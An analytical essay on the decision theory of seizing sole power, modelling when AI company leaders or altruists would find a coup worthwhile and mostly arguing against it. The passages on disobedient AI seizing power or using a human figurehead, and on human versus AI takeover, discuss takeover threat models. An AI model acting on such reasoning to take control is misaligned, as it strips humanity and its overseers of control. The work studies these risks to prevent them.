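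The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a more flexible rule, in which the cut-off for ignoring small chances can vary from one decision to another. He argues that nobody can demand infinite precision, but this shows at most that people may ignore tiny chances. A would-be ruler who took them into account would not be irrational under Smith's rule.

### Giving small chances less weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps small chances in the calculation but allows people to give them less weight. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person assigns each outcome a utility and a probability, and has a separate attitude to risk, represented by a function r that turns probabilities into weights. According to *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), r must rise continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

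To value a gamble, start with the utility of the worst outcome. Then, for each better outcome in turn, add the extra utility it would bring, multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next, and P₂ the chance of getting at least the second, the formula is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

For an attempt that can only succeed or fail, this becomes F + r(p)(W − F), and the attempt is better than not trying when

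r(p) > (S − F) / (W − F)

One risk function Buchak discusses, r(p) = p², gives a 1% chance of success a weight of only 0.01%. If failure (F) is worth 0, not trying (S) is worth 100 and sole control (W) is worth 20,000, the attempt has an ordinary expected utility of 200, twice that of not trying, but a risk-weighted value of only 2. Sole control would have to be worth more than 1,000,000 to justify the attempt, compared with 10,000 under the ordinary calculation.

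Partial success also matters less. The earlier three-stage plan had a 15% chance of holding at least one country (worth 500) and a 7.5% chance of controlling the world as well (worth 1,000 in total), and the value of partial success made it slightly better than not trying. With r(p) = p², the plan's value falls from 112.5 to 0.0225 × 500 + 0.005625 × 500, or about 14.

Buchak's theory lets someone value the long-term future enormously and still be cautious about gambling for it. In ordinary expected utility theory, a person who declines a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning must value the prize at less than 10,000 times what they would lose. In Buchak's theory, they may value it more than that and decline because they dislike the odds. But the theory doesn't require caution, and many people instead give small chances too much weight.

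Buchak's theory doesn't rule out fanaticism either. As long as r(p) is above zero, a large enough prize can make up for how small it is, and Buchak accepts that her theory also needs some probability so small that people may ignore it. Another problem is that the theory violates the independence axiom, which says that if someone prefers A to B, they should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Critics argue that people who violate this axiom can be led through a series of choices that leaves them worse off.

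### Do opposite chances cancel out?

A common reply to the mugger is that he might just as easily reward Pascal for keeping the wallet. If every tiny chance of a vast good comes with an equal chance of an equally vast harm, the two cancel out and the choice depends on ordinary considerations.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, replies that the chances would have to be exactly equal, because if the stakes are large enough, even a tiny difference between them will dominate the calculation. There is little reason to expect the chances to be equal for a seizure. Someone might come to rule the world without trying to, but trying surely makes it more likely. If an attempt raises the chance from one in a billion to two in a billion, and sole control is worth 10¹⁸, the attempt adds a billion in expected value.

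The objection does point to the harm a failed attempt could do, which the simple formula leaves out. Failure could start a nuclear war or leave the world under the control of a disobedient AI, and someone who values the future without limit should count these outcomes as vast losses. Suppose an attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 10¹² and a two-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −10¹². The prize adds a million to the expected value and the disaster subtracts two million, so the person shouldn't try. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same stakes would strongly favour an attempt.

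Nobody can measure probabilities that small well enough to know which of two is larger. A usurper who relied on the size of the future would be basing the decision on a difference between two guesses. That is a good practical reason to distrust the calculation at such odds, but it doesn't show that the chances cancel.

### Attempts with a 5% or 20% chance

Pascal gave the mugger odds of one in 10 quadrillion. A 5% chance is 500 trillion times higher, and people often take a 5% chance seriously, for instance when they try a medical treatment that will probably fail. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero does nothing to discourage a coup with a 5% chance of success, because that chance is 500 times Buffon's cut-off.

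The table gives the utility that sole control must exceed for an attempt to be better than not trying, with F set at 0 and S at 100.

| Chance of success | Ordinary expected utility | Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 2,500 |

At a 20% chance of success, the ordinary calculation favours an attempt by anyone who thinks sole control would be more than five times as good as the life they would otherwise have. Valuing control that highly takes considerable ambition, but it doesn't require unbounded utility or a belief that there will be 10³⁰ future people. A utility ceiling of 1,000 would still rule out an attempt with a 5% chance, but not one with a 20% chance. Buchak's kind of caution has more effect at these odds, raising the required value fivefold at 20% and twentyfold at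 5%, though only for people who are cautious in that way.

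## How much better is sole control than a large share?

The leader of a successful AI company may lawfully end up with one of the largest fortunes in history. Sole control would be much better for the leader only if that fortune left some of their wants unmet.

A preference is satiable if more resources soon stop helping to satisfy it, and insatiable if more resources always help. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses oxygen as its standard example of a satiable want. A diver whose air runs out will fight to reach the surface, but nobody with enough air keeps stockpiling canisters. The wish to improve the world is insatiable, because there is nearly always something left to improve. Someone who wants both is insatiable overall, since they could always put more resources into improving the world. The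 page is about AI systems, but the reasoning applies equally to people.

If a leader's preferences are satiable, a large lawful share is almost as good as owning everything, so S is close to W and the threshold is close to 100%. If the leader's preferences are insatiable, everyone else's share may be worth a great deal to them, and the threshold may be low.

### One leader, four sets of preferences

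Suppose a leader's present fortune is 1 unit of resources and the future holds 10¹² units. The leader's lawful share of the future is 1%, or 10¹⁰ units, and a failed attempt to seize power leaves them with the 1 unit they have today. If that unit is $1 billion, the whole future is worth about nine million years of current world output.

If utility is linear in resources, the threshold is (10¹⁰ − 1) / (10¹² − 1), or about 1%. If utility is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable. The lawful share provides ten such increases and sole control would provide twelve, so a seizure would risk ten to gain two more, and the threshold is 10/12, or about 83%.

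Failure is mild in this example. If failure instead left the leader with only a thousandth of their present fortune, the logarithmic threshold would rise to 13/15, or 87%, while the linear threshold would stay at about 1%.

Logarithmic utility never quite stops rising, so it is insatiable in a very slow way. Many people probably have some wants that fade like this and others that don't. A simple way to represent both is to add a small linear term to the natural logarithm (ln):

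u(x) = ln x + kx

Here x is the leader's resources and k is the weight on the linear term. With k = 10⁻¹¹, W is 27.6 + 10 = 37.6 and S is 23.0 + 0.1 = 23.1. F is practically 0, so the threshold is 23.1 / 37.6, or 61%. With k = 10⁻⁹, W is 27.6 + 1,000 = 1,027.6 and S is 23.0 + 10 = 33.0, so the threshold falls to 3%.

The table shows the threshold for several lawful shares of the same future.

| Lawful share | Linear | Logarithmic | Mixed, k = 10⁻¹¹ | Mixed, k = 10⁻⁹ |
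|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 85% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | 70% | 12% |
| 1% | 1% | 83% | 61% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 67% | 49% | 1.8% |

With a weight of 10⁻⁹, the linear term supplies about a billionth of the value of an extra dollar at the leader's present fortune. It supplies as much of that value as the logarithmic term only once the fortune has grown a billionfold. The leader might live modestly, sincerely say that they have enough, and still have preferences that favour an attempt with a 4% chance of success. Neither the leader nor anyone else could detect this from how the leader spends money now.

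The size of the future also affects the threshold for someone with mixed preferences, though not for someone with purely linear ones. If the future were a thousand times larger, the threshold for k = 10⁻¹¹ would fall from 61% to 1.3%, because the linear term would dominate. With purely logarithmic utility, the threshold would rise to 87%, because the lawful share would provide thirteen of the fifteen tenfold increases that sole control would provide.

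A desire that looks limited can also turn out to require unlimited resources. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI with a modest goal might keep using resources to make success more certain, or to protect what it had achieved until the end of time. Similarly, someone who wanted only a home that was safe forever might feel that no amount of defence was enough.

The writer Wei Dai has suggested a reason why a small linear component might not decide the matter. If the linear and satiable parts of someone's values could have made a deal before learning how large their universe was, the linear part would have given up its claims in small universes in return for more influence in enormous ones. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai recalls proposing that a person could rationally act as if the parts had made this deal, and so let the linear part give way in a universe as small as ours. Dai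 accepts that many people who value resources linearly won't be persuaded. Nobody actually made the deal, and a leader tempted by sole control has a motive to reject the argument on that ground.

### How common are unlimited wants?

For *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Each person chose a prize in an imaginary lottery. As one of the researchers explained in ZME Science, the prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the odds of winning were the same for each. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

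In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Between 8% and 39% of people in each country wanted as much as they could get. This minority tended to be younger, live in cities, and place more value on power, success and independence.

Every prize was equally likely, so someone with logarithmic utility would choose $100 billion just as readily as someone with linear utility. The minority who chose it wanted more money, but the survey can't show how much more they would have risked to get it. The majority's answers are more informative, because anyone with even a slight linear desire for money should have chosen the top prize. But people picturing an ideal life may think of a nice house and time with their family, and forget what else $100 billion could do.

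In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain recounts that some economists objected to the findings, citing Richard Easterlin's conclusion from American surveys between 1975 and 1991 that people's wants grow as fast as their incomes. Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the same surveys with all participants included. They found that people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants among ten listed goods, and that only about half of participants wanted a lot of money. The goods included a second car and a holiday home, so this is weak evidence about people who could own a galaxy.

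### When everyone becomes much richer

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that very large growth would weaken the motive to take more than a fair share. Suppose the world's resources total 1 and two actors hold half each. If the total grows by 50%, an equal split gives each actor 0.75, while an actor who took 90% would have 1.35. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each 500, while taking 90% gives 900. To someone who has 0.5 today, both would be enormous gains, and the difference between them seems small.

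The threshold formula gives the same result. This example assumes that an actor who tries to take 90% and fails is left with their original 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the attempt needs a 41% chance of success to be worthwhile if growth is 50%, and a 92% chance if growth is thousandfold, because failure would then mean missing a much larger gain. With linear utility, the threshold rises only from 29% to 56%.

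Drexler doesn't think the logarithm captures this perfectly. It treats going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 as being as valuable as going from $100 million to $200 million, but most people who live on $100,000 would care much more about the first doubling. He concludes that the value people see in an outcome depends on how much they already have when they choose. His argument therefore works only if they make one decision before the growth happens. A leader who already had 500 might see 900 as nearly twice as much.

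There is some evidence that people's wants do change in this way. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Zhechen Wang describes two experiments in which people imagined starting a new life in a fictional society. The researchers randomly assigned them to a wealthy group, which chose among mansions and sports cars, or a poorer group, which chose among shabby houses and old cars. Afterwards, the wealthy group reported a stronger desire for wealth. The experiments involved only imagined wealth, but surveys covering more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions also found that better-off people wanted wealth more. This seems to conflict with Bain and Bongiorno's second study, although a person can want to be richer without wanting any particular item on a list.

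People with satiable preferences may care more about being certain of a share than about its size. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) discuss "resource-satiable" values, which a small part of a very large economy could almost fully satisfy. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life, an increase in its giving from nothing to 0.1% would matter much more than an increase from 0.1% to 10%. They call a guarantee of such minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

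The same reasoning applies to a leader's own share. In the earlier example, a guaranteed 1% of the future gave a leader with logarithmic utility a threshold of 83%. If the leader thought there was a 50% chance of losing that share and keeping only their present fortune, the threshold would fall to 42%. A guaranteed share of 0.01% would give a threshold of 67%, so a small guaranteed share would discourage this leader more than a larger but uncertain one. The small guaranteed share would do almost nothing to discourage a leader with linear utility.

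Bostrom and colleagues also think that most people get less and less value from additional power. They suggest that most would much rather be certain to have power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of none, even though both options give power over one life on average. This is a plausible guess about typical people, but it may not hold for the people who run AI companies, few of whom are typical.

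### What one person could do with a galaxy

Spending on oneself brings less and less extra benefit, so very rich people should eventually turn to wants that fade more slowly. Many people hope that abundance will therefore make the powerful generous, since helping others is one such want. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think most resources will go to whichever wants fade most slowly, but they doubt that these will be altruistic.

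A selfish want can also be linear. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves, twice as much as 1,000. Another person might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to themselves. If technology made such things possible, personal pleasure might no longer have the low limit it seems to have today.

Moorhouse and MacAskill cite billionaires as evidence that wealth doesn't automatically lead to generosity. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return after inflation. They give about $50 billion a year to charity, or roughly 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence, and it is even weaker as a sign that billionaires have linear wants, because much of the other 94% stays invested and some of its owners plan to give it away later.

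Most of the resources in the universe are also very far away, and people often care less about benefits that arrive later. Suppose the linear part of a leader's preferences concerns galaxies that they couldn't use for 1,000 years, and the leader discounts future benefits by 1% a year. Those benefits then count for about 0.004% of their full value, so a weight of 10⁻⁹ becomes about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the threshold rises from 3% back to 83%.

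Life extension could undo some of this. Bostrom and colleagues think that people who expect to live extremely long lives may become more patient, because they could enjoy the distant benefits themselves.

### Dividing the universe by trade

Even a leader with linear preferences may not need to own everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Similarly, two groups could each get nearly everything they wanted if people who wanted a fairly familiar utopia took the Milky Way and a smaller group that wanted as much happiness as possible took every other reachable galaxy.

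This kind of trade raises S. Suppose a leader wants only distant galaxies and everyone else wants only the Milky Way. The leader could exchange their 1% of the Milky Way, plus a few favours, for almost all the distant galaxies. If this gave the leader 99% of what they valued, the threshold would rise from 1% to 99%. If many other people also wanted distant galaxies and the leader could get only half, the threshold would be 50%. These figures assume that everyone keeps the bargain.

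There are other reasons to trade. Some people might want resources soon while others are happy to wait, and some might accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Two groups might also share the same resources. If one wants beings to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, they could create beings who are both.

But trade helps much less when both sides have linear preferences and need the same resources for different purposes. Similar values can even make a deal harder. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship would satisfy both her and Bob. Two AI company leaders who both want to fill the universe with their own ideal minds may be in the same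 position as Annie and Bob.

The timing of trade also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who have some wants with diminishing returns and one that is linear in resources could get most of what they want while giving up little, if they bargained before becoming rich. Once they are rich, only the linear want remains, and satisfying it takes a lot of resources.

A world with many owners also leaves room for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value of the future, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. A leader who fears extortion has less reason to be content with a large share, because a sole ruler would have no rivals to make threats.

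### Rank and domination

Only one person can be the most powerful in the world, however the universe's resources are divided. Economists call this kind of status a positional good because its value depends on how much other people have. Making everyone a thousand times richer would not change their ranking.

Drexler admits the desire for status limits his argument. He thinks abundance would help somewhat, since large differences in wealth could coexist with high living standards for all. He considers the desire for power over others a more serious problem, partly because it makes weaker actors fear for their security. He believes good defences could keep weaker actors safe even if they had fewer resources, but leaves the details for further work.

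How much a leader values ruling over others can change the threshold considerably. For the leader with logarithmic utility and a 1% lawful share, S is 23.0 and W is 27.6, which gives a threshold of 83%. If the leader values ruling at an extra 20, W rises to 47.6 and the threshold falls to 48%. At an extra 100, the threshold falls to 18%. If the leader dislikes ruling and values it at −5, the threshold rises to 102%.

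Several experiments have tried to measure whether people value power over others for its own sake. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people in six countries. They looked for two ways of splitting money between two strangers that a participant liked equally, then let the participant pay to choose between them instead of leaving the choice to someone else. The participant had no reason to care which split was chosen and made the choice in private, so any payment had to be for the power itself.

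Among the 1,514 people for whom the researchers found such a pair, 41.4% paid to keep the choice and 18.8% paid to avoid it. Those who paid to keep it gave up an average of 8.2% of their money. People who valued power more tended to view authoritarian government more favourably.

*Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019) found that about 36% of participants valued power over another person's pay. Most of these people would give up more than 10% of their potential earnings to set the other person's pay themselves, but nothing to get the same result without making the choice. Almost nobody paid for this power when the recipient was a charity, or when a computer would pick the amount at random. These participants seem to value personally deciding what happens to another person, so a ruler who left every decision to AI might enjoy ruling less.

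Neri and Rommeswinkel found in *Decision Rights* that most participants who valued the right to decide did so because they disliked interference, rather than because they enjoyed power over others. A leader like that might be satisfied with a secure share and freedom from other people's control. But a leader who regards every law and regulator as interference would have to rule to escape them completely.

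Status is different from power. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015), a review of earlier research, defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference people receive from others, and finds that well-being and health appear to depend on it. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tested whether people want high status or higher status than others. They gave 226 students false ratings from their group. Students felt slightly better when they alone had high status than when everyone did, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. They felt no better when everyone had high status than when everyone had low status. Participants in a separate survey of 715 people preferred to outrank others even if that meant lower absolute status.

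Sole control would put a leader above everyone else, but nobody can take voluntary deference by force. A usurper might have the obedience of billions of people but the sincere admiration of very few, while a founder who shared the benefits of AI could become one of the most admired people in history. S might therefore be higher than W for someone who cares mainly about status, though admiration may not satisfy someone who wants to dominate others.

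Most participants in this research were students or members of the public, and the experiments on power involved small sums of money. There appears to be no comparable evidence on how the leaders of AI companies value domination, or resources thousands of times greater than their own. In Bain and Bongiorno's survey, the people who wanted unlimited money tended to value power and success. People who rise to the top of large companies plausibly do too, so the majority's modest wishes may be a poor guide to what AI company leaders want.

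## Can someone with good intentions use the argument?

An altruist who cares equally about everyone never runs out of uses for resources, because another galaxy could always hold more happy lives. Punishment barely deters them, since their own death or imprisonment matters little compared with the lives of everyone who might ever exist. If a failed attempt left the world no worse off, F would equal S and the threshold would be zero. Any chance of success would then justify an attempt, if the altruist would rule better than whoever would otherwise shape the future.

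The altruist may also expect something terrible to happen if they don't seize power. AI systems might seize it for themselves and leave nothing that people would value, or a cruel rival might take control first. On this view, someone who could prevent that but holds back because coups are wrong is putting their own moral purity ahead of billions of lives. The altruist also doesn't have to be willing to gamble on tiny probabilities, since the chance of success might be quite high.

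### Would a human ruler prevent AI takeover?

Readers of Forethought's report on coups argued about this on the forum LessWrong. The post announcing the report suggested that working against coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people do it. One reader replied that, on those numbers, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen.

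Suppose a future without any takeover is worth 100, human takeover 90 and AI takeover 0. If the chance of AI takeover is 30%, leaving things alone is worth 70 on average, while a human takeover that rules out AI takeover is worth 90. With these values, the human takeover is better whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

This assumes that a human takeover is just as likely to replace an AI takeover as to replace a future without one. Finnveden, a co-author of the report, thinks it would mostly replace futures without an AI takeover. Few people would be willing to help a coup leader supervise the AI, so a disobedient system could easily keep the power for itself. If the AI hands power to the leader instead, it was probably obedient, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

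In the extreme case, the 30% of futures that would have ended in AI takeover still do, and the coup only lowers the value of the other 70% from 100 to 90. The average is then 0.7 × 90, or 63, which is worse than the 70 from leaving things alone. The coup would raise the average only if it prevented more than about 26% of the AI takeovers that would otherwise happen.

A coup could prevent some AI takeovers by ending a reckless race to build more powerful AI. Finnveden agrees that a coup would end the race inside one country, and thinks a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon afterwards. The argument doesn't work in a close international race. Another participant pointed out that a disobedient AI might leave a human leader in place for as long as that was convenient. Finnveden accepts this, and thinks that whether such a case counts as human or AI takeover is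 partly a question of definition. Either way, an altruist who became an AI's figurehead would not have stopped the AI from taking control.

Human takeover may also be more than a tenth as bad. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking it would be worse than AI takeover. He argues that developers train AI to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. People can also be sadistic or vengeful, and they are more likely than a very capable AI to make disastrous mistakes. If the two kinds of takeover are equally bad, replacing one with the other achieves nothing.

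But Davidson based this partly on how pleasant AI models seemed in early 2025, and he warns that later models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success more than kindness. He also accepts that an AI takeover would be strong evidence that training had failed. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version recalled that several people had considered the question before and decided instead that human takeover was probably better.

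### The prize is a difference

Altruists can easily overestimate what they would gain by seizing power, because they also value the good that other people would do with the future. A selfish leader with linear preferences who owns 1% of everything already gets 1% of the value of sole control. If an altruist owns the same share and the other owners would use their resources half as well as the altruist would, the value of the future without a seizure (S) is already 50.5% of its value under the altruist's sole control (W). The altruist would therefore gain W − S, or 49.5% of W.

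That difference can be negative. Suppose shared control is worth 60, and the altruist's rule is worth 90 if their judgement is sound and 20 if it isn't. If the probability that their judgement is sound is q, their rule is worth 90q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 70q, on average. This is more than 60 only if q is above 40/70, or about 57%. Someone less confident than that should decline sole control even if they could have it for certain.

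If success is uncertain, the harm from failure matters too. In the table, a failed attempt is assumed to lower the value of the future from 60 to 40, perhaps by starting a war or discrediting everyone who works on AI safety.

| Confidence in own judgement | Value of own rule | Threshold probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | None is high enough |
| 60% | 62 | 91% |
| 70% | 69 | 69% |
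| 80% | 76 | 56% |
| 90% | 83 | 47% |
| 100% | 90 | 40% |

Even an altruist with perfect judgement would need a 40% chance of success. A larger future wouldn't lower that threshold if all the values grew in proportion.

### How much confidence is reasonable?

According to Forethought, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future if careful reflection led nearly everyone to the correct moral views and motivated them to act accordingly. But others would reach those views too, so shared control would also go well and a seizure would gain little. If reflection leads people to different conclusions, the altruist has less reason to expect their own to be right. The case for a seizure depends on most people staying wrong and the altruist being one of the exceptions.

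Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar point in *Considerations for growing the pie*, which compares increasing the total available to everyone with increasing one's own share. He advises altruists to think of giving power to themselves or their friends as giving it to well-meaning people with equally good judgement, who may go on disagreeing about important things. Few altruists would give control of the whole future to a randomly chosen colleague who was just as sincere and clever.

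Shared control can also go fairly well when most people are wrong. Suppose only 10% of people have the right values, and rule by anyone else would be worthless. A randomly chosen dictator would then achieve 10% of the best possible future on average. If power were shared, the 10% could trade away what they cared about less for what they cared about more, and might achieve 40%. An altruist would have to be more than 40% sure of being in that 10% for sole control to look better.

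Someone who starts with good values may not keep them. *The value of moral diversity* points out that a person who seizes power alone might end up surrounded by people who depend on them completely and won't argue forcefully for different values. Someone who is 80% sure that their judgement is sound, and 70% sure that it would stay sound in those conditions, is only 56% sure of both. That is just below the 57% needed even when success is certain.

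Davidson thinks a ruler with secure power and abundant machines might behave better after taking over than before. Much of the cruelty of past rulers came from fear of being overthrown or a need for other people's labour, and such a ruler would have neither motive. But no one has ever held power that secure, so the idea is untested. King Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home, but his unchecked rule in the Congo was horrific. Although his agents there wanted rubber, a motive an AI-rich ruler would lack, the contrast is still a reason to doubt that someone who is decent under supervision will stay decent without it.

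Being willing to seize power is also a bad sign. Davidson thinks people who would do it are more likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of AI company leaders have sound judgement, and that 5% of those leaders would attempt a seizure, compared with 20% of the rest. Of every 1,000 leaders, 30 with sound judgement and 80 without it would try, so only about 27% of those who tried would have sound judgement. An altruist about to try may know reassuring things about themselves that these figures leave out, though narcissists often believe reassuring things about themselves too.

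There are two replies to this. Davidson argues that whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for cooperation, law and property than on its long-term goals, so an altruist's willingness to seize power might be evidence of a lack of restraint but not of bad aims. A reader commenting on William MacAskill's 2025 post *How to make the future better* argues that AI could change who succeeds, because a seizure might require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight. The usual selection for ruthless people might then weaken. Either reply could be true, but relying on them would be risky because someone with bad aims could make the same defence.

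### If every altruist reasoned this way

Other people with strong convictions can make the same calculation. Suppose ten project leaders have different values but equal chances of winning, and each values shared control at 60, their own rule at 90 and anyone else's rule at 20. If all ten try to seize power and one succeeds, each has a 10% chance of 90 and a 90% chance of 20, for an expected value of 27. Each could expect a better outcome by their own standards if nobody tried, because they value shared control at 60.

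In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applies this kind of reasoning to altruists who try to spread their own values. Everyone can use their resources to enlarge either the total or their own share, and nearly everyone would prefer a world where people enlarge the total. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. Christiano asks what someone should do if the other player is a perfect copy of them. Betrayal seems foolish, because the copy will presumably make the same choice. He thinks similar reasoning can justify cooperation between groups that are alike but not identical.

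How far this applies to a coup is debatable. If an altruist's rivals decide independently, the altruist can argue that holding back won't cause them to hold back too. Christiano also has a more ordinary reason, which is that altruists depend on other people's support and are more likely to get it for projects that most people consider good. His argument persuaded at least one opponent, whose essay on the website Reducing Suffering had recommended spreading one's own values. The opponent later added a note disowning the essay wherever it encouraged betrayal in dilemmas of this kind.

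A reader of Stein-Perlman's post objected that the people who get ahead are often those who persuade everyone else to enlarge the pie while they arrange to take it. The reader proposed rules that stop anyone from taking it, as free-software licences stop a project's leader from locking out other contributors. Stein-Perlman also allows people to claim and defend a fair share. An altruist can therefore resist other people's attempts to seize power without trying to seize it themselves.

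If several people with good intentions could each act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to try. This is known as the unilateralist's curse.

### What people can pay for together

Shared control has another advantage, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains with a simple model. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. People in the model care about their basic needs, private projects such as simulated copies of themselves, and a shared good such as new civilisations full of happy people. They value a dollar spent on private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. The table shows how $100 trillion would be spent.

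| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people agree to contribute equally to the shared good, each dollar that one person gives raises $10 billion for it. That person values this twice as much as spending the dollar privately, but a lone ruler has nobody to make such an agreement with.

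A perfectly impartial ruler would still fund the shared good. But a ruler with linear preferences, once their basic needs are met, spends everything else on whatever they value most per dollar. If unchecked power made them prefer their private projects even slightly, the shared good would get nothing. People acting together would fund it even if they were all rather selfish, so shared control protects against such a change in values.

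The result depends on whether people cooperate. Everyone would like the others to pay for the shared good, and Forethought found no reliable voluntary way around this, so it favours governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. Without such a government, one ruler may do better than many separate owners, because one person's private wants take fewer resources to satisfy than everyone's. Even with cooperation, a ruler could sometimes spend more on the shared good. If 100 people shared 1,000 units and each insisted on keeping one, they would have 900 left for it, whereas a ruler who kept one would have 999.

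People also tend to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they keep doing so, spreading power won't increase the total given. And a majority might pay for something bad, such as excessively harsh punishment.

Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, a speculative way for a lone ruler to cooperate. If the universe contains enough beings who reason as the ruler does, the ruler could treat choosing to fund a shared good as evidence that the others will fund it too. This could give even a selfish dictator a reason to be generous, but only if the dictator accepts an unusual and disputed theory of choice.

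### When every alternative is worse

An altruist can reply that shared control may not be available. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controls the first artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could defeat all opposition, so the result would be a dictatorship even if a democracy built it. In that case, S is the value of someone else's rule. If that person has a 30% chance of sound judgement, their rule is worth 20 + 70 × 0.3, or 41, and the altruist needs only to be more than 30% confident in their own judgement. But each rival can say the same about the altruist, and fear of rivals is itself dangerous.

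Another answer is to seize power on everyone's behalf and govern by a compromise between all their values. Stein-Perlman thinks this would remove his worry about betraying people who reason the same way, and most of his worry about overriding people's values. It would do less to reduce the risk of being wrong, and little to win the support of people who never agreed to it.

The altruist's case for seizing power is strongest in an emergency. Imagine that a company is about to release an AI that will almost certainly take over, and that the future is worth only 15 if nobody stops it. Rule by the altruist would be better even if their judgement is unsound, because it would still be worth 20. If they are 50% confident in their judgement, their rule is worth 55 on average. If a failed attempt would lower the value of the future to 10, they need only about an 11% chance of success for trying to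 match the expected value of doing nothing. Anyone who accepted these numbers and cared about the outcome would find it hard to do nothing.

But the calculation has to include every other way of stopping the release, such as warning the government, telling the public or shutting the system down. If one of these would probably work, S is much higher than 15. The person judging whether the emergency is real also stands to gain absolute power if it is.

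Stopping the danger doesn't require keeping the power either. Once the danger has passed, the altruist can restore shared control, worth 60, or keep ruling, and must be more than 57% confident in their own judgement to prefer ruling. They could promise from the start to give the power back. MacAskill recommends that powerful new AI institutions be temporary unless renewed, and cites Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements and replaced them about nine years later. Intelsat's members could hold one another to those terms, whereas nobody could force a sole ruler to keep a promise.

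## Why seize power if a bargain would leave everyone better off?

The threshold formula treats the value of not trying (S) as fixed, but other people can raise it. A government that feared the head of an AI company might seize power could offer that person more money, more influence or a public office in return for staying within the law. Both sides would lose something in an attempt, whoever won, so some offer should be better for both than a fight.

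James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) points out that two states could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing on a division that reflects their chances of winning it. Many scholars had thought it was enough to show that each side expected to gain more than it would lose by fighting, but this doesn't explain why the two sides didn't bargain. Similarly, showing that a seizure of power has a high expected value doesn't explain why the parties wouldn't bargain instead.

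### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, whoever wins, so it is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If they settle peacefully, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A prefers the settlement when x is above p − a, and B prefers it when x is below p + b. Both therefore prefer any share for A that satisfies

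p − a < x < p + b

The divisions that both sides prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, so a range exists whenever fighting costs anything. Fearon gives the example of two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even chances. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

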